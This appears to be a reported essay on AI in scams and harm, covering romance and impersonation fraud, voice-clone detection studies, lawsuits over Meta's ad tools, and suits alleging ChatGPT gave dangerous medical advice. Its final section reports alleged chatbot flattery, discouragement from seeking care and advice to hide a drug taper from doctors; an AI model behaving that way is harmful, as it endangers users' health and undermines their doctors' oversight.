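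In this case, AI generated the woman on the video calls. Police traced the scam to Nigeria, where people presumably invented the job in Australia and collected the money. Neither account establishes whether a person or a language model wrote Bonnie's messages. The video calls may have mattered more than the messages, because a careful person would use a call to check that someone is real.

After his wife of 43 years died, Simon, a man in New York State, went online for company and met Emily, who took $800,000 from him over a few months. FRONTLINE's *Most Scam Victims Get No Help and Some End Up Losing More* (2026) used leaked documents and cryptocurrency records to trace his money to a compound in Myanmar. The reporters also found Emily's fake profile and hundreds of pages of his conversations with her.

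This is unusually good evidence of where a scam came from, but it does not show what AI did. People certainly built the operation and took the money. Workers at such compounds commonly use AI to translate and draft messages, so some of Emily's words may have come from a model.

In many other cases, the evidence of AI is an outsider's guess. A Chicago-area man named Grant lost $70,000, including a $40,000 loan, through a fake investment app. FOX 32 Chicago's *Loving A Lie* showed screenshots to a cybersecurity expert, who decided in five seconds that AI had generated the profile. He may well be right, but scammers used stolen photographs and scripted flattery long before they had AI, and a screenshot often can't show which method they used.

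### Someone who half knew

Jean Booth was 43 and recently divorced when a man calling himself Donnie Fanelli messaged her on a dating site in January 2025. He claimed to be a soldier overseas. Fortune's *I want to cry, I want to vomit* (2026), an Associated Press story based on more than 10,000 messages, reports that she sent him over $90,000 in 237 days. They never met or spoke on the phone.

The story documents no use of AI. Another woman who had exchanged messages with Donnie told Jean "He's a bot", but people often use that word for any fake account. When a reporter texted a number linked to him, someone replied "piss off", which suggests a person was involved at least at that point.

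Fraud claims usually require the victim to have relied on the lie, and Jean had doubts from early on. The table lists some of her payments.

| When, in 2025 | What had happened | What she then paid | Did she rely on Donnie's story? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | He refused to give her the address of the house where they would live | $7,600 for work on the house | Yes |
| Early April | He failed to come home on April 1 and claimed that he had been locked up | $3,000 for food and medicine | Yes |
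| Late April | She found his face in a stranger's wedding photos, and he would not send a dated picture | About $9,000 for paperwork | Probably, because he claimed that someone had stolen his photos |
| After early May | She had met another woman who thought she was his partner, and had reported him to the police | $5,000 when he claimed to be stuck in Turkey | Doubtful |
| August | He failed to arrive and claimed that he couldn't get a plane ticket | $5,000 | Doubtful |

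Jean had sent $27,000 by the time she found the wedding photos, so she sent at least $63,000 afterwards. A defense lawyer would say that she knew the truth by then and kept paying.

The Delaware ruling on the car-parts company helps Jean somewhat, because it treated buyers as willfully blind only if they had deliberately avoided the truth. Jean tried to find out the truth by paying for image searches, asking for proof and driving to an address he had once given her. But it would be hard to argue that she still believed him after she told the police he was a fraud.

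But people can rely on something they think is only possibly true. Suppose that in August Jean saw a one-in-five chance that Donnie was real and in danger, and saw it only because of his messages. If she sent $5,000 because of that chance, her payment depended on the lie as much as a payment from someone who had no doubts. The claim would fail only if she would have paid even when certain that Donnie did not exist, perhaps to keep the messages coming. That would be closer to paying for a companion app, except that an app's customer knows the price and Jean kept hearing that the next payment would bring him home.

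Donnie also made her feel guilty for doubting him. When she wondered whether he mainly wanted money, he asked, "How can you love a man and not believe him?" She apologized and sent the $7,600. A scammer should not be able to escape liability by wearing down a victim who kept noticing the truth.

A federal prosecutor would not have to prove reliance, because the Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that the federal fraud statutes do not require it. The greater difficulty is finding a defendant. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind these scams.

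AI could have made Jean's doubts easier to overcome. Donnie canceled a video call and refused to send a dated photo, probably because he could not produce either. Bonnie passed a similar test with David. Jean's image search worked because Donnie had used a real man's pictures, but a search would find no original for a newly generated face.

Knowing someone's real identity is not enough to decide whether to trust him. Another man who contacted Jean admitted that he was a Nigerian posing as an Englishman. They became friendly, and he promised never to ask for money. But in October he asked for help buying shoes to sell at a market stall, and she sent him $400.

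### What the official figures count

Americans reported losing $1.3 billion to romance scams in 2025, in more than 49,000 reports to the Federal Trade Commission. The Journal's *She knew he wasn’t real. She was in love with him anyway* reports an increase of at least 14% over 2024. Reported losses to all kinds of fraud rose 25% to a record $15.9 billion. In 2024, the FTC recorded $5.7 billion in losses to investment scams, more than for any other category.

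None of these figures shows how much of the fraud involved AI. Victims rarely know whether a model wrote what they read, and David might have reported the same $47,000 if a human actress had played Bonnie. A romance-baiting case can also count as either romance or investment fraud, because the victim falls in love first and invests later.

Even with perfect information, it would be unclear how much of a loss to attribute to a person and how much to an AI. If a worker writes to a Turkish pastry chef through translation software, one could attribute the whole loss to AI, because the two could not have talked without it, or very little, because the worker chose what to say. In David's case, the question is instead whether he would have paid without the video call.

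The totals also miss most losses. The FTC estimates that fraud losses in 2024 were close to $200 billion. Reported losses that year were $12.5 billion, according to C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), or about 6% of that estimate. If true losses had stayed the same in 2025 but victims had reported 8% of them, reported losses would still have risen to about the 2025 total. Losses probably did grow, but the rise in reports can't show how much they grew or that AI caused the growth.

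Different organizations also hear from different victims. The 2025 romance figures average about $26,500 per report, while FOX 32 Chicago cites a Better Business Bureau average of $2,000. The FBI received nearly 18,000 romance fraud complaints in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), far fewer than the FTC received in 2025.

### Shame, families and debt

Simon asked reporters not to print his full name because he was too ashamed to tell most of his family. He still had to repay $185,000 he had borrowed, and he owed tens of thousands of dollars in tax on retirement savings he had lost to the scammers. Then another scammer offered, for a fee, to connect him with the Secret Service to get his money back.

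The Associated Press and FRONTLINE interviewed 58 Americans, aged 32 to 90, who had lost money to various kinds of online scam. They included doctors and IT professionals. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) reports that all of them felt alone and confused afterwards. Several had considered suicide and two had attempted it. Only one recovered any money, in a settlement with her bank. The interviewees had all agreed to talk to reporters, so their experiences can't show how common such harm is among all victims.

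Victims of romance scams lose a relationship as well as money. Ally Armeson, who runs a charity for cybercrime victims, told the Associated Press that the person who gave them purpose turns out to be "a ghost they can't even mourn". Friends who would comfort a widow may only tell a victim who misses her invented partner that she should have known better.

The damage to families often begins during the scam. Jean's sisters and friends warned her about Donnie and questioned her judgment. Donnie told her they were the same people who had supported her unhappy marriage, and she began to avoid them. In a first-person account for AARP, Al Levine describes lying about why he was withdrawing his investments and brushing off his daughters when they tried to stop him. Neither account establishes that AI was involved, but a persona that can answer at any hour would make it easier to replace the people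 who might have intervened.

The harm to Jean went beyond the $90,000 she paid Donnie. She used her rent money for the payments and became homeless. She put her belongings in storage and moved in with her parents in Ohio, with whom she had a tense relationship. She also thought about killing herself.

### The people who type the messages

Many of the people who send these messages are victims too. Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, accepted what he thought was a customer service job in Bangkok. He says kidnappers seized him at the airport and took him to KK Park, a heavily guarded compound in Myanmar, where he spent four months. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) reports that he saw criminals there using AI to run scams.

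The United Nations reported in 2023 that traffickers had forced hundreds of thousands of people to work as online scammers in Southeast Asia, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Wu (2025), in *Inside the compounds of Asia's $10 billion scam industry*, describes 16-hour days spent texting strangers. Workers who miss their targets may face violence. Inflated charges keep them in debt, and one worker told Gressel and colleagues that his bosses had billed him for "breathing seaside air".

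Responsibility for defrauding Simon and others therefore doesn't rest simply with the person at the keyboard. Koorimannil knew that Ella was a lie, but men with electric batons watched him as he told it. Gressel and colleagues want governments to treat people in his position as victims, give them immunity from prosecution and help them return to ordinary life.

Raids have freed some workers from scam compounds. More than 7,000 people left compounds in Myanmar during one crackdown in 2025, but the scams kept running, according to PBS's *Myanmar has declared a zero tolerance policy for cyberscams*. Satellite images later showed at least 25 new compounds deeper inside the country.

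Cheaper AI could reduce the demand for trafficked workers by doing much of their texting. But Gressel and colleagues expect pressure on the compounds to push gangs toward automation. A gang that needed only a few people to run the sinker could work from an ordinary apartment, which would be much harder for police to find than a guarded compound.

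## Stolen faces and voices: relatives, doctors and financial advisers

A scammer who imitates a victim's daughter, a television doctor or a famous investor can use trust that already exists, whereas whoever played the invented Bonnie and Donnie had to earn it. The person whose face or voice is copied is also a victim, and a remedy for one victim may not help the other.

### A daughter's voice on the phone

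On July 9, 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, answered the phone and heard what she took to be her daughter sobbing. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving, and that the police had her phone. A man then came on the line claiming to be the daughter's lawyer and asked for bail money. Brightwell withdrew $15,000 in cash and followed his instructions. In a second call, she was told to pay another $30,000, but her grandson and a family friend intervened, and she learned that her daughter was safe at work.

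News reports disagree about the phone number the scammers used. In FOX 13 News' *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, the call came from a different number, and the scammers' story about the police explains why. Other accounts say the number appeared to be her daughter's. This matters for whether the scammers could have cloned the daughter's voice. If they faked her number, they must have known something about the family and could have looked for recordings of her voice, but if they called from an unrelated number, they may have been dialing strangers.

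"There is nobody that could convince me that it wasn't her," Brightwell said of the voice to a local television station. AI Incident Database's *Sharon Brightwell* calls the voice "purportedly" cloned. Nobody seems to have had a recording of the call to analyze, so the main evidence of cloning is that Brightwell recognized the voice.

Cloning a voice is easy. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) outlines the usual method. A neural network called an encoder turns a speech sample into a numerical description of the voice. A second network, the decoder, uses that description to read out any text the scammer types. The decoder can also convert a recording of another speaker into the cloned voice, so a scammer could record himself sobbing and make it sound like the person he is impersonating. The FTC warns that a short clip from social media is enough. McAfee, which sells protection against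 online fraud, put the minimum at three seconds in a 2023 report cited by AARP.

The script also requires only crying and a few sentences in the daughter's cloned voice before the fake lawyer takes over, and he can use his own voice.

### Whether it was a clone

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people in the United States with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11%. Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They were right about 67% of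 the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Clones did less well in *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a larger study of 100 American public figures. Its 1,290 listeners judged a clone to be the same person as its source 59% of the time. But they matched two real recordings of the same person, made on different occasions, only 69% of the time, 10 points more than for clones. They also mistook two different people for one 26% of the time.

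Listeners were seven or eight times as likely to accept a clone as a similar-sounding stranger in the first study, and about twice as likely in the second. Brightwell's certainty about the voice is therefore some evidence of cloning, but it doesn't rule out a good actress. Crying disguises a voice, and a mother who has just heard about a car crash isn't listening as calmly as someone comparing two recordings. Scammers were making these calls long before they could clone voices. If a caller's sobbing convinces only one parent in ten, the caller can dial more parents, and reporters will mostly hear from the ones who were convinced.

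Most listeners in these studies did not know the speakers, whereas Brightwell had known her daughter's voice all her daughter's life. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the voice that well. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) offers slight support for this. In that study, 65 followers of two online content creators watched an animated character that spoke in a clone of the creator's voice. Participants who recognized the voice often remarked on how it differed from the original. But they were relaxed, the clone came from a free system, and the character's stiff face made everything seem artificial. It would be hard to get ethics approval for an experiment on frightened parents.

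Advice to listen for signs of a fake may not help. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people the openings of scam calls, half read by humans and half by generic AI voices. The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They relied on pauses and filler words such as "um", which the researchers had written into every script. The study used only two human and two AI voices, so the low score may reflect those four voices more than people's general ability to spot a fake, but scammers can easily script the signs that people listen for.

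General suspicion can also lead people to reject real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether voice clips were real. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. But they correctly accepted only 64.1% of the real voices, down from 72.7%. The players were volunteers and the two games used different recordings, so the drop may not reflect a change in the public. If it does, some parents might hang up on a child who really has crashed the car. Calling the child back on a known number is safer than judging the voice. Brightwell's caller said that the police had the phone, presumably to prevent such a call.

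Cloned voices are also hard to prove in larger cases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 973* records an allegation that a ring in Montreal used cloned voices of grandchildren to take $21 million from Americans in 46 states. The IRS's announcement of further charges in the case, *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar “grandparent scam”* (2026), does not mention AI. It alleges that callers posed as arrested grandchildren, fake lawyers invented a "gag order" to keep victims from telling their families, and fake bail bondsmen collected the cash at the door. The defendants have not been convicted. The scheme allegedly began in the summer of 2021, well before ElevenLabs released its cloning service, so the early calls probably used human voices.

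The AI section of the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) states that victims claimed to have lost over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. But the bureau labels a complaint as AI-related only when the victim mentions AI, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The figure can therefore leave out victims who didn't suspect a cloned voice and include victims who mistook a person imitating the voice for a clone.

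### Doctors who never recommended the pills

A forgery is usually easier to prove when the scammer publishes a video, because the person in it can see it and sometimes recognize the original footage. David Taylor-Robinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool who works on children's health, found out when a colleague emailed to ask, "Are you aware you are on TikTok?", according to Misbar's *Investigation Reveals Deepfakes Health Professionals Pushing Supplements* (2025). He had no TikTok account. Someone had taken footage of him at a Public Health England conference, talking about health differences between the north and south of England, and altered it so that he seemed to be discussing menopause.

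The British fact-checking charity Full Fact investigated and found many more. eWeek's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation* reports that the videos sent viewers, mainly women going through menopause, to the American company Wellness Nest to buy products such as probiotics and Himalayan shilajit, a tar-like substance that seeps from mountain rock. Full Fact's *Revealed* lists other doctors and academics scammers copied for similar videos, including the late television doctor Michael Mosley and the nutrition professor Marion Nestle. Wellness Nest told the charity that it had nothing to do with the videos and could not control its affiliates around the world. Affiliates are outsiders who earn a commission on the sales they bring in, so the seller may not have made or ordered the videos.

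TikTok at first decided that the videos of Taylor-Robinson did not break its rules, according to Boucher (2025). It later removed them and blamed a moderation error for the delay, Aesthetics Journal's *HCPs impersonated in AI-generated wellness ads* reports. The removal took six weeks and several complaints. Facebook left up a fake clip of Hilary Jones, a British television doctor, with a label showing that fact-checkers had examined it. The label may stop viewers from buying the product, but the clip still shows Jones appearing to sell it.

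Full Fact's investigation examined the videos, not the health of the people who bought the products, so it did not show that any patient was harmed. The most likely harm is money wasted on a useless supplement. A worse outcome is possible if a woman takes probiotics for bleeding after menopause, which can be a sign of cancer, and delays seeing her doctor. Nobody has documented such a case in connection with these videos.

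Looking up a doctor's credentials would expose an invented doctor, but not a copy of a real one. Checking the license number that Character.AI's Emilie gave would have revealed a problem, but a search for Taylor-Robinson finds a real university professor. Only a careful viewer would wonder why a specialist in children's health was selling remedies for menopause. Pravda Association's *Fake Doctors* (2026), a Polish brief, argues that the false profiles found so far belong to "an entire business", so removing one video at a time is unlikely to stop the fraud.

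### Financial advisers and Meta's advertising tools

In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, investors tried to hold Meta liable for this kind of impersonation. They had responded to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram for private investment groups. Kevin O'Leary, an investor on the television show *Shark Tank*, appeared to promote one group, and Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, appeared to promote another. Neither was involved. The groups promoted a cheap Chinese stock in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which the organizers persuade others to buy a stock they already hold, then sell their own shares after the price rises and leave the other investors with the loss.

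The investors say they lost more than $300 million, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. The group that used Subramanian's name promised 95% accuracy and returns of 30% to 40% a day. At 30% a day, $1,000 would grow to about $247,000 in a month of trading. *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026) quotes a description of the ads as "facially ridiculous". Few people would accept such a promise from a stranger, so the investors probably trusted the ads mainly because of the borrowed names.

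Section 230 normally protects a platform from claims over ads that someone else wrote, but the investors argued that Meta had helped write these. Its Advantage+ Creative tools use AI to rewrite and extend an advertiser's text. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Judge Richard Seeborg said that when a reporter tried Meta's tools, they generated a pitch the reporter had not written, offering people who live paycheck to paycheck a steady weekly income from "our proven system". Because the complaint alleged that the scammers had used the same tools, the judge found it plausible that Meta had created some of the fraudulent statements. He reasoned that the statements were still Meta's creation even though Meta would not have written them without the scammers' prompting.

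A judge at this stage assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the investors did not have to prove that AI wrote a particular sentence in an ad. The reporter's test shows only what the tools could do.

Lawyers disagree about the ruling. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, thinks it should worry a lot of company boards. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, argue that Meta should have kept its immunity because a generative tool depends on what the user enters and works the same way for lawful and unlawful purposes. That is a good defense of software that decides who sees an ad, but a weaker one for software that writes the ad, because the software may add a claim, such as "proven system", that the scammer never thought of.

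A better objection is that Meta's text may not have mattered much. The scammers chose O'Leary and Subramanian, and a line about weekly income would probably have sold little stock without them. At trial, the investors would have had to show that Meta's additions helped deceive them.

They are unlikely to get that trial, because the judge dismissed the case in June 2026 under the 1998 law on securities suits. American Banker describes the case as it stood after the March 2026 order, which allowed claims for aiding and abetting fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment to continue. It is unclear whether the investors have appealed. Other plaintiffs can still cite the Section 230 ruling, but no other court has to follow it.

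Financial advisers whose likenesses scammers had used to promote similar schemes brought a separate case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*. Their original complaint blamed Meta's algorithms for spreading the ads. Judge Seeborg dismissed it because the central wrong, using the advisers' likenesses to fake an endorsement, was "exclusively undertaken by the scammers". The advisers then dropped their claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation took place only in WhatsApp group chats, according to The Next Web (2026). Those chats are encrypted, so Meta can't read them. Meta called the concession "fatal", and in August 2026 it was still arguing that Section 230 covered the remaining claims.

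The AI tools helped the investors' argument more than they could help the advisers'. An investor can say that Meta's words helped deceive her, but an adviser's complaint is about the use of his face, whoever wrote the text around it. People whose likenesses are copied don't always lose, though. In *Forrest v. Meta Platforms* (2024), another California judge let the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest pursue Meta over scam ads that used his likeness. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* describes that ruling as a forerunner of *Bouck*.

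It is hard to tell from the FBI's figures how often AI contributes to such losses. Victims reported losing $632 million to AI-related investment scams in 2025, out of more than $8 billion for all investment scams. The FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims don't realize how much AI may be involved, but it could also be that most of the scams didn't use AI.

### A false Brad Pitt

A scammer can also use a stolen identity in a romance scam. Anne, a 53-year-old Frenchwoman, told the television channel TF1 in January 2025 that she had lost €830,000 to someone posing as Brad Pitt. In February 2023, someone posing as Pitt's mother messaged her on Instagram and said that Pitt needed a woman like her. "Pitt" wrote the next day. Anne was suspicious at first, but he sent her poems and declarations of love, and eventually proposed.

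The first large payment was €9,000 in customs fees for gifts he claimed to have sent. He said his divorce from Angelina Jolie had frozen his bank accounts. Later he said he needed treatment for kidney cancer and sent AI-generated photographs of Pitt in a hospital bed. Anne was getting divorced from a wealthy businessman, and her €775,000 settlement went to the scammers.

Victims of celebrity impersonation can read news about the real person that contradicts the scammer's story. When magazines showed Pitt with his girlfriend, the scammers sent Anne a fake news report in which an AI-generated presenter announced his relationship with a woman called Anne. That reassured her for a while. She broke off contact in the summer of 2024, after Pitt and his girlfriend made their relationship public.

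AI clearly played a part here, since the pictures survive and the real Pitt was never in that hospital bed. It is less clear how much the pictures contributed, because many viewers found them crude and Anne already loved the man writing to her before she saw the hospital images. Unlike an OnlyFans creator who lets an agency write in her name, Pitt had not agreed to be impersonated. His representative responded by warning fans not to answer unsolicited messages from actors who have no social media accounts.

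Pitt's name appeared in an embarrassing story, but Anne suffered far more, even after the fraud ended. So many people mocked her online that TF1 withdrew the program. She had lost her money, and she said she had tried to kill herself.

### The FTC's rule on impersonation

The United States has a rule specifically against impersonation, but it mainly protects institutions. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), which took effect in April 2024, forbids falsely posing as a government body, a business or one of their officers, and falsely claiming their sponsorship or approval. Impersonating a private person to get money was already a deceptive practice under the FTC's general test. The rule adds the power to seek civil penalties from violators, as Mondaq's *FTC's New Impersonation Rule Takes Effect Today* notes.

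When it issued the rule, the agency proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals. It cited harm to both consumers and the people impersonated, and warned that deepfakes could make the problem much worse. The extension does not appear to have become law. The last step listed in *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, a timeline by the watchdog group Truth in Advertising, is a hearing on January 17, 2025.

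The table applies the current rule to the four impersonations, as if all of them had taken place in the United States.

| Person copied | What the deceived person lost | What the copied person suffered | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightwell's daughter | $15,000 | Perhaps her mother's trust in a real emergency call | Not to the daughter's voice, but it would apply to a caller who posed as a court official |
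| David Taylor-Robinson | The price of a supplement; no harm to health documented | Weeks of complaints, and his face on advice he never gave | Not to his face alone; possibly to a false claim that his university or a health agency approved |
| Savita Subramanian | Part of the $300 million that investors claim | Possibly blame from people who lost money | Yes, if the ad falsely claimed a link with Bank of America |
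| Brad Pitt | €830,000 | Unwanted publicity | No |

This leads to odd results. After Anne broke with "Pitt", the scammers tried to get more money from her by posing as an FBI agent called John Smith. The rule would cover their impersonation of this invented agent, but not their impersonation of the film star for whom she had given up her divorce settlement.

An extension to individuals would close that gap but still leave enforcement to the FTC. Victims who wanted to sue would have to rely on other laws, which have different requirements. Anne would have to show that she believed the lie and paid because of it. Pitt's claim would be that someone used his name and face without permission, so he would not have to show that anyone was deceived.

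The copied person and the audience also need different remedies. A clear "AI-generated" label on the video of Taylor-Robinson would warn patients, but it would not give him back control of his face. If he had sold his likeness to a supplement company, he would have no grievance, but a patient could still wrongly believe that he had written the advice. Both are protected only if the copied person consents and the audience knows that the recording is AI-generated.

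The FTC also proposed making companies liable for supplying goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, someone will use for illegal impersonation. For a voice-cloning company, "reason to know" might include repeated complaints about a customer who uploads other people's voices. A company that checked whether the speaker had agreed to the cloning would have a better defense. This part of the proposal might have helped Brightwell more than the ban, because a software company is easier to find than whoever took her cash. But she would first have had to show that the voice was a clone.

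## ChatGPT and medical advice: alleged harm without a false identity

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him bad medical advice for months and that he nearly died from following it. The chatbot had no doctor's name or face, and he knew he was using software. If his allegations are true, a chatbot can do serious harm without impersonating anybody. His suit is one of at least four brought against OpenAI in 2026 over advice on health or drugs.

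### Weeks in a recliner

The *Winters Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026) quotes many of the chats but gives only Winters's side. He became ill in 2022, and he says several doctors largely dismissed his symptoms. In 2024 he was diagnosed with an overgrowth of bacteria in the small intestine and with chronic prostatitis. That June he began asking ChatGPT about geography, politics and the Bible, and later about his health. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to see a healthcare provider. According to the complaint, such advice became rarer the more he used ChatGPT. By March 2025 it was telling him what doses of supplements to take in the morning, at midday and in the evening.

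On June 4, 2025, he had a dizzy spell at home. Four days later a worse one forced him to stop in the middle of a sermon. Church staff called medics, who examined him and said he appeared stable. He took leave from work and spent most of his time in a recliner because he felt faint whenever he moved around. ChatGPT attributed his symptoms to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control heart rate and blood pressure, and assured him he was right to stay reclined.

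On June 10 he was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. From the floor he sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far he was from his chair. According to the complaint, it told him how to scoot back and did not tell him to get medical help. When he wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". It also used the language of his faith, describing completing some stretches and breathing exercises as "a form of worship". In late June, according to the complaint, it suggested that his condition would be serious only after another 8 to 10 episodes.

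Hours before his collapse, he told ChatGPT about a tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". On the morning of July 13 he had chest pain, could hardly breathe, and called 911. Doctors found massive blood clots in both lungs (pulmonary embolism). Such clots usually form in the deep veins of the legs or pelvis, so the tenderness may have been a warning. He survived, but needed inpatient rehabilitation and several weeks of help with walking, eating and dressing. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* quotes him as saying he also lost his job, his ministry and his home.

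### What the advice may have caused

According to the complaint, the hospital's doctors concluded that the embolism developed because Winters had moved so little, and thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. These opinions lead to different cases against OpenAI. If the weeks in the recliner produced the clots, ChatGPT harmed him by encouraging him to stay there. If he already had clots in early June, the harm was mostly the delay in finding them. Both could be partly true if small clots made him dizzy and the dizziness kept him in the chair, where larger ones formed.

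The argument about delay looks stronger. Winters was too dizzy to move around much, so he might have spent June in the recliner whatever ChatGPT said. But people close to him were urging him to see a doctor, and he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain he didn't need one, so a firm "go today" would probably have persuaded him to go. It is less certain that a doctor would have found the clots, because the medics on June 8 had judged him stable. A hospital would have had a better chance of finding them after June 10, when he couldn't walk to the bathroom.

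The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* quotes OpenAI as responding that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. The company added that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions" oversimplifies the issue. That is partly fair, because doctors had let Winters down before he relied on ChatGPT. But OpenAI also promotes its products for health. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which invites users to upload their medical records. In the launch announcement, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Not a Doctor*, OpenAI boasted of "hundreds of millions of people" asking health questions each week. Winters had already left the hospital by then, so the launch is better evidence of what OpenAI encourages now than of what it encouraged in 2025.

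The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o, the model Winters used, had become overly supportive and disingenuous. OpenAI was describing an update it withdrew in late April 2025, more than a month before the first dizzy spell. The admission shows that the company knew flattery could be a problem, but it doesn't explain the answers Winters got in June.

### Sounding like a doctor

Most of the eight claims in the complaint don't depend on impersonation. Four allege that ChatGPT is a defective product or that OpenAI designed it carelessly and gave poor warnings. Others concern unfair business practices, privacy and chief executive Sam Altman's decision to speed up GPT-4o's release. The fifth claim in the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke two California laws on medical licensing.

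One of these laws forbids practicing medicine without a license or claiming to be authorized to practice it. Winters can therefore argue that diagnosing dysautonomia and recommending drugs was unlicensed practice whether or not ChatGPT called itself a doctor. As in Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI, a court must decide whether a company practices medicine when its software gives the advice. OpenAI would have a harder time than Character.AI blaming someone else, because no outside user created the character Winters talked to.

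The claim under the other law, AB 489, is weak. The law bans AI from implying that it has a health care license. It took effect in January 2026, nearly six months after the embolism, and ChatGPT doesn't claim a license in any of the messages quoted in the complaint. The lawyers rely on the chatbot's use of Winters's medical history and on its confident tone, but a medical encyclopedia also sounds confident without implying that it has a license.

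The complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Winters thought ChatGPT was qualified "by license or otherwise" to give medical advice. Lawyers use "on information and belief" for something they think is true but can't yet confirm. The phrase is odd here because Winters's lawyers could have asked him what he believed.

ChatGPT's assurances to Winters, "I've got your back" and "You're never alone", were false in another way, because they implied a loyalty that software may not be able to feel. They probably made him more willing to follow its advice. But its use of his pastor's vocabulary and its memory of earlier chats, neither of which required a lie, may have mattered as much.

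California lets some unlicensed practitioners treat people if they disclose that they have no license. According to the complaint, this exemption does not cover anyone who recommends stopping prescribed drugs, or who diagnoses and treats people in a way that risks serious harm. In its notice, OpenAI said only that ChatGPT could make mistakes and that users should check important information. A fuller notice might have satisfied the disclosure requirement, but the exemption still would not have covered dangerous treatment.

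### The other suits

The Next Web repeats a report that Winters's suit was the first known case over bad medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as medical advice, because Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott had already sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the death of their 19-year-old son, Sam Nelson, who had asked ChatGPT about using drugs. According to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, he told it that kratom, a herbal drug, had made him nauseous. His parents allege in their complaint that ChatGPT then suggested, without being asked, a small dose of the anti-anxiety drug Xanax, and that the combination was likely to kill him.

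Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT was "presenting itself as an expert in dosing and interactions". That comes closer to claiming credentials than anything in Winters's complaint, but it is the lawyers' description, and it could refer to an explicit claim of expertise or just to an answer that gave a dose in milligrams. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes OpenAI's reply that Nelson had used an earlier version, since withdrawn, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

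The September suit concerns a man who asked for advice on treating his mental health problems. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports the suit's claim that the advice broke California law and led to a crisis. "Unlicensed" here means that ChatGPT has no license, whether or not it claims to have one.

The October suit concerns the death of a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who grew up in a Chinese village. The Israeli news site Ynet reports in *אל תספרי לרופא* (2026) that she began talking to ChatGPT in February 2023 and found companionship in it. Severe epilepsy later forced her to take leave from Amazon, which dismissed her in November 2025. She had until February 11, 2026, to find another employer or lose her right to work in the United States. She was struggling to find words, even in her native dialect, and suspected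 that the cause was lamotrigine, the drug that controlled her seizures.

Her parents allege that GPT-4o, in conversations in Chinese, gave her a plan to go from 400 milligrams a day to none in 25 days. They say it told her to hide the plan from her doctors and encouraged her to continue when she had seizures. She died in February. OpenAI again said the version was no longer available and that newer ones respond better in urgent situations.

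The suit alleges that the plan went against the approved guidance for lamotrigine. The length of the schedule may not be the main problem, because the drug's US prescribing information recommends reducing the dose in steps over at least two weeks. A neurologist would first have asked whether someone with severe epilepsy should stop at all, and what she would take instead. The alleged secrecy was worse than the schedule. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can't replace a doctor, and a doctor can't correct its advice if the patient has agreed to deceive them.

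Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes the claim as one of "effectively practicing medicine without a license". Like Winters, the engineer apparently trusted a companion that sounded knowledgeable. None of these allegations has been proved in court. The advice alleged in each case would have been just as dangerous if the system had begun every reply by stating that it was an unlicensed computer program.

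### A case of bromide poisoning

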